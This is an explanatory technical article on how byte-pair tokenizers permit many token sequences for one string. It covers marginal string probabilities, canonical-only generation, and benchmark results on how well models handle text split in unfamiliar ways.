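# Non-canonical tokenizations and the prompt-boundary problem in language models

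## How does text become tokens, and why can one string be encoded in many ways?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. The models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude operate only on numbers, not letters. Each number stands for a token, which is a short string such as a common word, a word ending or a punctuation mark. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number before the model processes it.

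Most texts can be split into tokens in many ways, but the tokenizer always returns the same split. Researchers call that split the canonical tokenization, and any other split of the text into tokens in the model's vocabulary a non-canonical tokenization. The distinction matters because models do not respond identically to every split. The mismatch between letters and tokens also causes the prompt-boundary problem, in which a prompt ends partway through what would have been a single token and the model's continuation is worse as a result.

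### Vocabulary, encoding and prediction

A model's vocabulary is its fixed list of tokens, usually tens of thousands or more. Encoding turns text into a sequence of these tokens, and decoding turns the sequence back into text by joining the tokens' strings end to end. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) takes its examples from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes "Hello, world" as three tokens: "Hello" (number 15496), the comma (11), and "world" with a space in front (995).

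Given such a sequence, the model gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability of being the next token, written p(vᵢ | v₁, …, vᵢ₋₁). The product of these terms over all positions is the probability of the whole sequence. To generate text, a program picks one token according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. The number 995 is only an index and carries no information about the letters w, o, r, l and d, so anything a model captures about the spelling of its tokens comes from training.

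A base model is trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned model is trained further on requests paired with answers. A chat template is the fixed format, usually special marker tokens, that separates the request from the answer in the model's input.

### Byte-pair encoding

Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE) to build the vocabulary and to encode text. Philip Gage published it in 1994 as a compression method that repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of bytes with a single unused byte. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it to machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). Their version merges characters into longer and longer strings.

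The learning phase runs once, on a large corpus:

1. The vocabulary starts as the set of single characters or, in many recent tokenizers, single bytes.
2. The algorithm counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in the corpus.
3. It joins the most frequent pair into a new token wherever that pair occurs, adds the new token to the vocabulary, and appends the merge to an ordered list.
4. It returns to step 2, and stops once the vocabulary has reached a size that the designers fixed in advance.

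The final vocabulary therefore holds the initial symbols plus one token for each merge. To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters or bytes and applies the merges in the order they were learned, until no more apply. The same text always yields the same tokens because no step is random.

When BPE merges two tokens into a longer one, it keeps both in its vocabulary, along with any shorter tokens they were built from. As Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, these retained tokens allow the same string to be encoded as several different token sequences.

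Before merging begins, a step called pretokenization splits the text by rule, mostly at spaces, and merges may not cross the splits. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch did this for efficiency, because if no pair crosses a word boundary, the algorithm can run on a list of distinct words weighted by frequency instead of on the running text. Their tokenizer marked the end of each word with a special symbol. GPT-2 instead keeps the space and attaches it to the front of the next word, so "one" after a space is token 530 and "one" without a space is token 505, and to the model these are unrelated entries.

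Pretokenization rules also determine how numbers are split. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tokenizer of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. A person would group them from the right, as 1, 000 and 000. Some newer tokenizers relax the rule about spaces, so a single token can cover several words.

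### One string worked through

The string `_cat`, an example from Zheng and colleagues, is short enough to work through in full. The underscore stands for a space. Suppose pretokenization has cut a tiny corpus into eleven chunks: `_cat` five times, `cat` three times (at the start of a line, where no space precedes it), `_c` twice and `_at` once. The initial vocabulary is `_`, `c`, `a` and `t`. Four rounds of learning then go as follows.

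| Round | Counts of neighbouring pairs | New token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `a`+`t` 9, `c`+`a` 8, `_`+`c` 7, `_`+`a` 1 | `at` |
| 2 | `c`+`at` 8, `_`+`c` 7, `_`+`at` 1 | `cat` |
| 3 | `_`+`cat` 5, `_`+`c` 2, `_`+`at` 1 | `_cat` |
| 4 | `_`+`c` 2, `_`+`at` 1 | `_c` |

The vocabulary now has eight entries: `_`, `c`, `a`, `t`, `at`, `cat`, `_cat` and `_c`. To encode `_cat`, the tokenizer starts from the four characters and replays the merges. The first turns `_ c a t` into `_ c at`, the second gives `_ cat`, and the third gives `_cat`. The fourth merge does not apply because `c` is no longer a separate token. The canonical tokenization is the single token `[_cat]`.

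This result depends on the order of the merges as well as on the vocabulary. If `_`+`c` came before `c`+`at` in the list, the same eight tokens would produce `[_c, at]`, and merging would stop there because no merge joins those two. BPE applies the highest-ranked merge at each step rather than searching for the shortest tokenization, so real tokenizers sometimes produce more tokens than necessary. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "tongueless" in Gemma, an open model family from Google. The canonical tokenization has three tokens, `_tong`, `uel` and `ess`, although `_tongue` and `less` are both in the vocabulary and would encode the word in two.

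The eight-token vocabulary can spell `_cat` in six ways:

- `[_cat]`
- `[_, cat]`
- `[_c, at]`
- `[_, c, at]`
- `[_c, a, t]`
- `[_, c, a, t]`

A four-character string has three gaps between its characters, and each gap can be cut or left uncut, so there are eight possible splits. Two of them are invalid because they require `ca` or `_ca`, which are not tokens.

For longer strings nobody would write out the list, but a short recurrence gives the count. Let N(i) be the number of ways to tokenize the first i characters, with N(0) = 1 for the empty string. The last token of any such tokenization ends at position i, and whatever stands before it is a tokenization of a shorter prefix. Hence

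N(i) = Σ N(i − |v|),

where the sum runs over all vocabulary tokens v that match the text ending at position i, and |v| is the length of v in characters. For `_cat`:

- N(1) = N(0) = 1, through `_`
- N(2) = N(1) + N(0) = 2, through `c` and `_c`
- N(3) = N(2) = 2, through `a`
- N(4) = N(3) + N(2) + N(1) + N(0) = 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6, through `t`, `at`, `cat` and `_cat`

With a real vocabulary, the number of tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text, since each added word multiplies the total by its own number of splits. Vieira and colleagues count 78 tokenizations of "Hello, world" in GPT-2. Geh and colleagues find 52 for the single word "Tokens" under the Llama 2 vocabulary, where its canonical form is `[Tok, ens]`. (Six letters allow only 32 splits, so the count presumably includes the space that the Llama 2 tokenizer puts in front of a text.) For the abstract of their own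 paper, Geh and colleagues find more than 10²⁶⁷.

### Storing and sampling every tokenization

A small graph can represent all 10²⁶⁷ token sequences, which are too many for any computer to list. Geh and colleagues use a multi-valued decision diagram, which has one node for each position in the string and one edge for each token that matches the text at that position. Each edge runs from the position where the token begins to the position where it ends. The paths from the first node to the last correspond one-to-one with the string's tokenizations. Cognetta, Zouhar and Okazaki (2024), in *Distributional Properties of Subword Regularization*, build an equivalent graph with finite-state machines and call it a lattice.

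The diagram for `_cat` has five nodes, numbered 0 to 4, and eight edges, because each of the eight tokens fits in exactly one place. Each further copy of `_cat` adds eight edges and multiplies the number of paths by six, so ten copies in a row need only 80 edges to represent 6¹⁰ paths, or about 60 million. According to Steger and colleagues, the computation needed to build the diagram grows only in proportion to the length of the string times the size of the vocabulary. Geh and colleagues note that counting the paths takes time linear in the number of edges.

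Experiments on non-canonical text usually need random tokenizations, which can be drawn from the diagram with equal probability. The method first works backward from the end of the string to compute W(i), the number of ways to finish the string from position i. For `_cat`, W(4) = 1, W(3) = 1, W(2) = 2, W(1) = 3 and W(0) = 6. The sampler then starts at position 0 and picks each edge with a probability proportional to the W of the node it leads to. It picks `_` with probability 3/6, `_c` with 2/6, and `_cat` with 1/6, then repeats the process from the new position. The sequence `[_, c, at]` has probability 3/6 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, as does every other sequence. Zheng and colleagues prove by induction that the intermediate counts always cancel, which leaves each path with probability 1/W(0). A sampler that chose among the available edges without weights would return `[_cat]` with probability 1/3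 and `[_, c, a, t]` with probability 1/12.

The meaning of "random tokenization" varies across papers. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, sample from the diagram of the whole string, so their samples can include tokens that straddle a canonical boundary. Geh and colleagues give an example of such a token. The canonical tokenization is `[Hyp, nop, atu, rist]`, and in the alternative `[Hyp, no, patu, rist]`, `patu` takes a letter from the canonical `nop`. Zheng and colleagues sample inside each canonical token separately, so they can only subdivide canonical tokens and could not produce this alternative.

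StochasTok, by Sims and colleagues, is narrower still. It splits a randomly chosen token into two, then repeats the process. Steger and colleagues point out that it misses some tokenizations. If "revolution" is one token and the vocabulary holds `re`, `vol` and `ution` but neither `revol` nor `volution`, no series of two-way splits can produce `[re, vol, ution]`. Comparing results from these samplers requires some care.

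BPE-dropout randomises the merging itself. Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita introduced it in *BPE-Dropout* (2019) to expose a model to varied splits of the same word during training. At each step, the tokenizer lists the possible merges, drops each one with probability p, and applies the highest-ranked merge that remains. It stops when none remain. At p = 0 this is ordinary BPE, and at p = 1 every word is split into characters. The usual setting is p = 0.1 during training and p = 0 afterwards.

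Two of the merges learned above can apply to `_cat` at the first step, `a`+`t` and `_`+`c`. With p = 0.1, `a`+`t` survives with probability 0.9, and encoding proceeds normally. With probability 0.09, only `_`+`c` survives, which leads towards `[_c, at]`. With probability 0.01, both drop out and the four characters stay separate. Following every branch to its end gives the last column below.

| Tokenization | Tokens | Uniform sampling | BPE-dropout, p = 0.1 |
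|---|---|---|---|
| `[_cat]` | 1 | 16.7% | 72.9% |
| `[_c, at]` | 2 | 16.7% | 16.2% |
| `[_, cat]` | 2 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| `[_, c, a, t]` | 4 | 16.7% | 1.0% |
| `[_, c, at]` | 3 | 16.7% | 0.9% |
| `[_c, a, t]` | 3 | 16.7% | 0.9% |

Two sequences of random outcomes lead to `[_c, at]`, so it turns up twice as often as `[_, cat]`. Cognetta and colleagues found that dropout is similarly uneven in real tokenizers, concentrating on a few splits of each word. They also prove that, under mild conditions on the merge list, there are words for which no value of p makes all splits equally likely.

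Uniform sampling is also biased towards fragmentation. The six tokenizations of `_cat` average 2.5 tokens, while the canonical one has a single token. Almost every possible tokenization of a long text splits most words into small pieces, so a uniform draw is almost never close to the canonical tokenization.

### How far a tokenization is from the canonical one

One of the two distance measures that recur in the experiments is the length ratio, the number of tokens in a tokenization divided by the number in the canonical one. For `_cat`, the ratio runs from 1 to 4. Zheng and colleagues get a range of ratios on real text by running BPE-dropout with p from 0.1 to 0.9. The ratio can fall below 1 (one tokenization of "tongueless" has a ratio of 2/3), but Ghosh and Jyothi consider such cases rare enough to treat the canonical length as the practical minimum.

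Character-level tokenization, in which every character is its own token, is at the upper end. Plain English text can't be split more finely than this, because each letter is a single byte. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so Chinese text can be split further, into individual bytes. The size of the range between the two ends depends on the language. According to Ghosh and Jyothi, the canonical tokenization of Tamil or Bengali in the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen3 model is already close to character level, which leaves hardly any meaningful alternatives.

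Edit distance counts changed tokens instead of total length. In the version that Steger and colleagues use, inserting a token adds 1 and deleting one adds nothing, so the distance from one tokenization to another is the number of tokens inserted. Getting from `[_cat]` to `[_, cat]` means deleting one token and inserting two, so the distance is 2. Moving the boundary in "Hypnopaturist" also gives a distance of 2, for inserting `no` and `patu`, although the length ratio stays at exactly 1. The measure is not symmetric, since the distance from `[_, cat]` to `[_cat]` is only 1. It is useful because it defines small neighbourhoods that a program can search even when the full set of tokenizations is astronomically large. The number of tokenizations at distance 2 from a given one grows at most with the square of its length in tokens.

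### The round trip works in one direction only

Encoding a text and then decoding the tokens returns the original text, but decoding a token sequence and then encoding the result may not return the original tokens. For example, `[_, cat]` decodes to `_cat`, which the tokenizer encodes as `[_cat]`. All six tokenizations in the example become `[_cat]` when decoded and re-encoded, so only the canonical one is unchanged.

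*What Language is This?* (2026) describes encoding as typically injective, meaning that different texts get different token sequences, so encoding is reversible. Decoding is not injective, because many token sequences decode to the same text. Terminology varies. *LangMAP* (2026) refers to canonical and non-canonical segmentations, while Vieira and colleagues call the full set of token sequences for a string its encodings.

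In GPT-2, the sequence 28254, 78, 11, 995 stands for "Hell", "o", a comma and "world" with its preceding space. It decodes to "Hello, world", the same text as the canonical sequence 15496, 11, 995. A person reading the text cannot tell which sequence produced it, and a log that stores only the text does not preserve the difference. If software later re-encodes that log, the model receives the canonical sequence, whatever the original was. For the model, the two inputs differ from the first token onwards, and Ghosh and Jyothi note that its training has consisted almost exclusively of canonical sequences. But a model generates one token at a time, and no step checks the output against the tokenizer, so it can in principle produce any of the 78 sequences for "Hello, world", each with its own probability.

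## How much probability does a model give to the other encodings?

A model gives probabilities to token sequences, so anyone who wants the probability of a string has to add up the sequences that spell it. Write p(v, x) for the probability of one tokenization v of the string x, which is the product of its next-token probabilities. The marginal probability of the string is the sum over all its tokenizations:

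p(x) = Σ p(v, x).

The ratio p(v | x) = p(v, x) / p(x) is the share of string x's probability that comes from tokenization v. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.009 to the canonical `[_cat]` and a combined 0.000852 to the other five tokenizations of `_cat`. The marginal probability p(x) is then 0.009852, and the canonical share is 91.4%.

Standard evaluations score only the canonical sequence, v*, instead of summing over all encodings. A sequence with probability p scores −log₂ p bits, and perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts a text, is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. Since p(x) is the sum of p(v*, x) and other terms that are zero or positive, the canonical probability is a lower bound on the string's probability. A perplexity computed from it can therefore make the model look worse than it is, but not better. Scoring only v* overstates the string's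 total bits by exactly −log₂ p(v* | x), which is 0.13 bits for `_cat`.

Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* that the probabilities a model gives to canonical encodings can add up to less than 1 over all strings, so they do not form a proper distribution. The model gives the remaining probability to token sequences that could never occur in canonical text.

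### Why the exact sum is out of reach

The backward recurrence that counts the paths through the decision diagram can't also add up their probabilities. It could if each edge had a fixed probability, but in a language model the probability of a token depends on all the tokens before it, so two paths that meet at the same position in the string can't share the rest of the calculation.

Geh and colleagues prove that deciding whether any tokenization of a string has a probability above a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They also prove that computing the string's marginal probability is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

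Both proofs start from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. A formula has n true-or-false variables and K clauses. Each clause lists up to three conditions and holds if at least one of them does. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of the variables makes every clause hold. Geh and colleagues turn the formula into a string with one `abc` per variable, followed by one `d` per clause. With the vocabulary `a`, `bc`, `ab`, `c` and `d`, each `abc` splits in exactly two ways, `[a, bc]` for true and `[ab, c]` for false, so each tokenization of the string represents one assignment.

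The accompanying model is constructed to give both splits of an `abc` the same probability, 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. It gives the k-th `d` a probability of 0.9 if the earlier tokens satisfy clause k, and 0.025 otherwise.

The formula with the single clause "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" becomes the string `abcabcabcd`. Seven of the eight assignments satisfy it, and their tokenizations each have probability 0.405³ × 0.9, or about 0.060. The tokenization for the eighth assignment, `[ab, c, a, bc, ab, c, d]`, has probability of about 0.0017, so a threshold of 0.030 separates it from the other seven. For any formula, a tokenization with probability above the corresponding threshold exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, so a fast search for likely tokenizations would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

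The counting proof uses the same string but sets the probabilities of the `d` tokens close to 1 for a satisfied clause and close to 0 for a failed one. The marginal probability divided by 0.405ⁿ is then within 0.5 of the number of satisfying assignments. In the example, this quotient is about 6.8, which rounds to 7.

These proofs use specially constructed models, and Geh and colleagues assume that a language model can represent any such set of probabilities. Models trained on ordinary text were also hard to search in practice. Geh and colleagues wrote a search that starts from the canonical tokenization's probability and abandons any partial tokenization whose probability has already fallen below it. As they lengthened a sentence word by word, the running time grew exponentially with the number of characters. The search never found a tokenization likelier than the canonical one, although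 a search stopped by the one-hour limit could have missed one.

### Estimating the sum by sampling

Importance sampling replaces the sum with an average. The method draws N tokenizations from a distribution q that is easy to sample from, and computes

p(x) ≈ (1/N) Σ p(v, x) / q(v | x).

Dividing by q corrects for how often the sampler draws each sequence, so the average is correct in expectation for any q that can produce every tokenization. With a poor q, an accurate estimate still takes a great many samples. Sampling from the model without constraints and keeping only the outputs that spell x would discard almost all of them.

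Geh and colleagues use one-step look-ahead, which Chirkova, Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman introduced in 2023. At each step, the sampler sets the model's probability for every token that does not match the upcoming characters to zero. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and draws a token from them. The weight p/q of a finished sample is the product, over all steps, of the total probability left after masking, before rescaling.

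For `_cat`, suppose the model's first-step probabilities are 0.009 for `_cat`, 0.001 for `_c` and 0.01 for `_`. A total of 0.02 survives, so the sampler picks `_cat` with probability 0.009/0.02 = 45%, and the weight of that sample is 0.02. With invented probabilities for the later steps too, the whole calculation looks like this:

| Tokenization | p(v, x) | Share of p(x) | Chance of a draw | Weight p/q |
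|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[_cat]` | 0.009000 | 91.4% | 45.0% | 0.020000 |
| `[_c, at]` | 0.000600 | 6.1% | 4.3% | 0.014000 |
| `[_, cat]` | 0.000200 | 2.0% | 33.3% | 0.000600 |
| `[_, c, at]` | 0.000030 | 0.3% | 12.5% | 0.000240 |
| `[_c, a, t]` | 0.000020 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.002800 |
| `[_, c, a, t]` | 0.000002 | 0.02% | 4.2% | 0.000048 |

The method's weakness is that it uses only one step of lookahead. Half the samples start with `_` because a lone space is a fairly likely token, even though `cat` is unlikely to follow it. Batches that miss `[_cat]` give an estimate of about 0.0015 on average, less than a sixth of the true value. Geh and colleagues saw the same on real strings, where the estimates furthest from the canonical probability came from batches with no canonical samples.

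### Where the probability goes

The canonical tokenization usually has nearly all of a string's probability. Llama 2, for example, puts an overwhelming share of the probability of "Tokens" on the canonical tokenization. Geh and colleagues also tested strings from OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. When the strings were short enough to sum over every tokenization, the canonical probability was as close to the true marginal as the sampling estimate was. On longer strings, the estimate settled near the canonical probability and was never meaningfully higher. The results on longer strings are weaker evidence because the sampler can miss a high-probability tokenization that starts with an unlikely token, which makes its estimate too low.

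There are clear exceptions, where a non-canonical tokenization is more probable than the canonical one. Gemma gives the canonical three-token form of "tongueless" a 0.474 share of the string's probability and the two-token form 0.518. For "Hypnopaturist", the canonical tokenization has a share of only 0.0004, while the alternative that contains `patu` has 0.9948. Scoring only the canonical sequence would overstate the model's loss by about 1.1 bits for the first string and 11.3 bits for the second.

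Longer passages can also have alternatives that are more probable than the canonical tokenization. Vieira and colleagues give as an example the opening of a Wikipedia article about the actor Robert Boulter, as it appears in WikiText, a widely used test corpus. Under GPT-2, the canonical tokenization has 2.7% of the probability and ranks fourth among those they enumerated. The alternatives differ from it in small ways, such as how they group line breaks and whether the space before an @ sign is its own token.

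### Models often write non-canonical text

Text that a model generates is a different case from text it is given to score. Geh and colleagues had models generate text without a prompt, then re-encoded it to check whether the original tokens were canonical. Longer outputs were more often non-canonical, and most non-canonical outputs were code or text in languages other than English.

Longer texts are more likely to be non-canonical because each token is another chance to break the canonical sequence. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) prove in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* that, in BPE and two other common schemes, later tokens can't repair a break. If each token has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing one, about 39% of 1,000-token texts will be non-canonical.

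Pretokenization complicates this a little. In GPT-2, the canonical tokenization of "Hi," followed by two line breaks uses one token for both breaks. If "I" comes next, the canonical tokenization uses a separate token for each break, so adding text can turn a non-canonical sequence into a canonical one. Chatzi and colleagues extend their proof to pretokenization only under certain conditions.

Vieira and colleagues define the canonicality rate Z as the probability that a text the model generates freely is canonical. Their results for three GPT-2 and three Llama models imply that Z is between about 25% and 57%. The GPT-2 texts were cut off at 1,024 tokens, and none of the texts had a prompt to keep them on an ordinary subject.

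Rates are lower when the model has a concrete task. Chatzi and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tasks in German: translation, spell checking, rephrasing and school mathematics. Between 5% and 29% of the outputs were non-canonical, and mathematics had the highest rate for both models.

Commercial services often hide the tokens they generate but bill by the token, so Chatzi and colleagues used the bills to look for non-canonical outputs. They sent each of 100 prompts 100 times and looked for pairs of answers with identical text but different token counts. At least one answer in such a pair must be non-canonical. In German, they found pairs from GPT and Claude models in at least one task. They found none from Gemini, although some of its outputs (under 1%) were non-canonical. Within a pair, the answer with more tokens cost up to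 15% more. For an OpenAI model that they label gpt5m, at least 7% of Turkish and Swahili prompts produced a pair.

Models also tend to repeat their own unusual splits. In longer German translations by another OpenAI model, Chatzi and colleagues tracked words that the model first produced in a non-canonical form. In 88% of cases, every later occurrence (up to ten) used the same non-canonical form, and in 10%, every later occurrence was canonical. The splits are therefore not independent, and the extra tokens do not average out over a long text.

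### Should an evaluation sum over tokenizations?

Cao and Rimell argued for summing a string's probability over its tokenizations in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021). Chirkova and colleagues examined whether to do this in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023). The results of Geh and colleagues suggest that summing makes no practical difference for most strings.

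Vieira and colleagues report a large difference in their paper on character-level models. They approximated the sum with a beam search, which keeps only the K most promising groups of partial tokenizations at each step, and measured the encoded length of a text in bits per byte.

| Model | Canonical sequence only | Summed, K = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 | 0.53 |
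| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| phi-4 (14B) | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The paper attributes the improvement to the models putting non-negligible probability on non-canonical tokenizations, and to the most likely tokenization of the corpus often being non-canonical. Increasing K from 2 to 128 changed almost nothing, so a few sequences must account for nearly all of the gain.

The size of the gain is hard to reconcile with the other findings. The test text was the first 4,000 bytes of the WikiText-103 test set, so a gap of 0.12 bits per byte adds up to about 500 bits. If that figure is accurate, the canonical sequence has only about one part in 2⁵⁰⁰ of the passage's probability. The passage's length alone can't explain such a small share. If the canonical share were 99% in each stretch of 40 bytes, the gap over 4,000 bytes would be about 1.5 bits.

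The kind of text probably matters more. WikiText puts spaces around punctuation and writes the hyphen in "guest-starring" as "@-@", unlike most training text. Yet even the Robert Boulter passage, with its canonical share of 2.7%, has a gap of only 0.03 bits per byte under GPT-2, which is not among the four models in the table. For ordinary English prose, the canonical probability seems to be a safe substitute for the sum. The only evidence for a large correction is one short passage in an unusual format, and it would be useful to test more of the corpus.

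### Is there extra signal in the other tokenizations?

Geh and colleagues also claim that non-canonical tokenizations carry useful "signal" even where they have almost no probability. Their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where the usual method picks the answer whose canonical tokenization is most likely after the question. They replaced that score with the sampling estimate of the answer's marginal probability, and chose the number of samples, k, on separate validation questions. Besides Llama 2 and Gemma, they tested Mamba, a small model with a different architecture. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy before and after this change, with k in brackets.

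| Model | HellaSwag | SocialIQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 59.6 → 60.4 (41) | 44.1 → 45.4 (238) | 30.8 → 33.1 (7) |
| Gemma (2B) | 54.7 → 55.8 (256) | 48.7 → 48.9 (140) | 30.2 → 31.0 (163) |
| Mamba (130M) | 32.4 → 31.6 (256) | 39.1 → 40.9 (256) | 16.6 → 22.3 (1) |

Eight of the nine changes are gains, but the largest, Mamba's on OpenBookQA, is suspect. OpenBookQA offers four answers, so blind guessing gets 25% right. Mamba's canonical accuracy is below that, and random noise in its answer scores would raise it towards 25% even without any knowledge of the questions. The best setting was k = 1, the noisiest available. The other eight changes average 0.9 points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a single accuracy is about 1.6 points, although a comparison on the same questions is more precise.

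The gains also depend on the estimate being poor. With enough samples, it converges to the marginal probability, which is close to the canonical probability, so the advantage should disappear. Geh and colleagues say that accuracy rises before convergence. The gains must therefore come from giving the non-canonical sequences more weight than the model does.

Ensembling could produce the same effect. Averaging several imperfect scores of the same answer is often more accurate than using a single score, because their errors partly cancel, and random tokenizations are an easy way to get several scores. Separating the two explanations would require averaging the same number of scores from another variation that preserves meaning, such as rewordings of the question, and tuning that average just as carefully. Geh and colleagues report no such control.

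The paper's best evidence against a pure ensembling explanation is a second experiment, which mixes the canonical score with a score from non-canonical tokenizations alone. For Llama 2 on OpenBookQA, tuning put 98% of the weight on the non-canonical score, and accuracy rose from 30.8% to 34.0%. With so little weight on the canonical score, the other tokenizations clearly carry information about the right answer. But the non-canonical score is itself a sum over many samples, and in the other eight cases the mixture changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.1 points. I would not call these results evidence that the other tokenizations carry information the canonical sequence lacks.

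### Forcing models to write canonically

The opposite remedy is to forbid the other tokenizations. Vieira et al. and Chatzi et al. proposed this independently, in papers posted within three days of each other.

Global conditioning, which Vieira and colleagues regard as correct in principle, sets the probability of every non-canonical sequence to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z, so that they total 1. This preserves the relative probabilities of all canonical sequences and brings the model closer to the distribution of its training data by exactly −log₂ Z bits. A program can sample from the new distribution by generating complete sequences and discarding the non-canonical ones, but each accepted sequence takes 1/Z attempts on average.

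The version that needs less computation works token by token, blocking every token that would make the sequence non-canonical and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. For BPE without pretokenization, a program only needs to check the last token together with the candidate. After `_c`, for example, it blocks `at`, because `_cat` would re-encode as a single token. It allows `a`, but then blocks `t`, because `a` and `t` would merge. A model that has started with `_c` therefore can't write "cat" and has to continue with another word, even if it fits poorly. Vieira and colleagues call the resulting distortion warping and show how importance sampling can correct it with extra computation.

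Vieira and colleagues tested both versions on Penn Treebank, a corpus of English sentences, and on WikiText. Global conditioning reduced the number of bits needed to encode a string by 0.8 to 2.0, on totals of 160 to 369. Blocking tokens saved at most 0.6 bits on Penn Treebank but up to 2.6 on WikiText, where it beat global conditioning for five of the six models. None of these savings is much above 1%. They also built the blocking into two GPT-2 models and fine-tuned them, hoping that parameters no longer needed for avoiding non-canonical tokens would improve other predictions. This saved at most 0.3 bits per string compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

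Chatzi and colleagues made the token-by-token version faster. Their sampler adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each token's log-probability, ranks the tokens by the result, and takes the first one that passes the canonicality check. This produces the same distribution as blocking and rescaling, but the program usually checks only one or two tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. They then compared the quality of the German outputs only in cases where normal generation had produced a non-canonical tokenization.

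| Task (measure, higher is better) | Model | Non-canonical outputs | Normal | Canonical only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (quality score) | Llama 8B | 6% | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| | Qwen 7B | 18% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Spell checking (1 − edit distance) | Llama 8B | 10% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| | Qwen 7B | 19% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Rephrasing (similarity) | Llama 8B | 6% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| | Qwen 7B | 5% | 0.89 | 0.88 |
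| Mathematics (accuracy) | Llama 8B | 22% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| | Qwen 7B | 29% | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Each difference is small enough to be chance, but canonical generation scored lower in six comparisons and higher in none, and Chatzi and colleagues accept that it performs slightly worse. They suggest that blocking sometimes forces the model onto an unlikely path, as in the `_c` example. They also note that canonical generation provably brings the distribution over token sequences closer to the training data, but may not do the same for the distribution over strings, which are what users read.

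The better remedy for a given text is the one that gives it more probability. Summing gives a string the probability p(x), while global conditioning gives it p(v*, x)/Z, which is larger exactly when the canonical share p(v* | x) exceeds Z. Most ordinary English easily meets this condition because its canonical share is close to 1. The Robert Boulter passage does not, because its canonical share is 2.7%, far below any of the values of Z implied for GPT-2. Forbidding its other tokenizations discards most of the probability that the model gave to the right text.

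## How well do models understand text that is split in unfamiliar ways?

A model can understand a tokenization that it would almost never write. Anyone who runs an open model can test this, because they can feed it any token sequence. For example, they can split an exam question into single letters and check whether the model still answers correctly. The text is the same as in the standard tokenization, so a model that ignored token boundaries would score the same on both.

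Models lose some accuracy on text split in unfamiliar ways, but the amount varies widely. One model keeps more than 90% of its score on English questions split into characters, while another loses 41% on questions in 27 languages.

### Twenty English benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B on 20 benchmarks, of which 11 are multiple choice and 9 ask for a written answer. They gave the models the questions in canonical tokens, in random tokens that subdivide the canonical ones, and in single characters. Retention is the score under a non-canonical tokenization divided by the canonical score.

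The table shows percent accuracy on six of the 20 benchmarks with canonical, random, and character-level tokenization, in that order. The last row shows average retention over all 20 benchmarks for random and character-level tokenization, in that order.

| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (school science, 4 options) | 86.4, 84.6, 83.8 | 76.2, 62.1, 53.8 | 77.0, 39.6, 32.4 |
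| MMLU (academic subjects, 4 options) | 71.7, 68.0, 64.4 | 68.2, 56.6, 44.2 | 59.5, 43.2, 30.4 |
| Winograd (pronouns, 2 options) | 72.4, 55.6, 45.8 | 74.4, 65.0, 61.4 | 72.4, 63.8, 53.4 |
| TriviaQA (short answer) | 70.0, 69.0, 66.2 | 76.6, 66.8, 63.0 | 70.0, 47.8, 35.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.3, 81.2, 78.8 | 82.0, 70.3, 66.0 | 73.9, 50.8, 38.1 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 88.2, 87.4, 88.2 | 88.8, 88.2, 83.8 | 77.0, 71.4, 69.4 |
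| Average retention, all 20 | 93.4%, 90.8% | 87.7%, 79.4% | 73.1%, 62.0% |

These averages combine very different results across models and tasks. On ARC-C, random tokenization lowers Qwen's score by 1.8 points and OLMo-2's by 37.4 points, although OLMo-2's canonical score is slightly higher than Llama's. But Qwen loses 26.6 points on Winograd when the text is split into single characters, more than either of the other models.

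Retention also overstates a model's robustness on multiple-choice questions, because guessing alone gets some answers right. With four options, guessing gets 25% right, which would count as 32% retention for OLMo-2 on ARC-C. Its character-level score of 32.4% corresponds to 42% retention. But its canonical score is 52 points above guessing and its character-level score is only 7.4 points above, so it has lost about 86% of its advantage over guessing. On MMLU, its character-level score is also close to the guessing rate. I would therefore describe Qwen as robust in English and OLMo-2 as fragile, despite OLMo-2's average retention of 62%.

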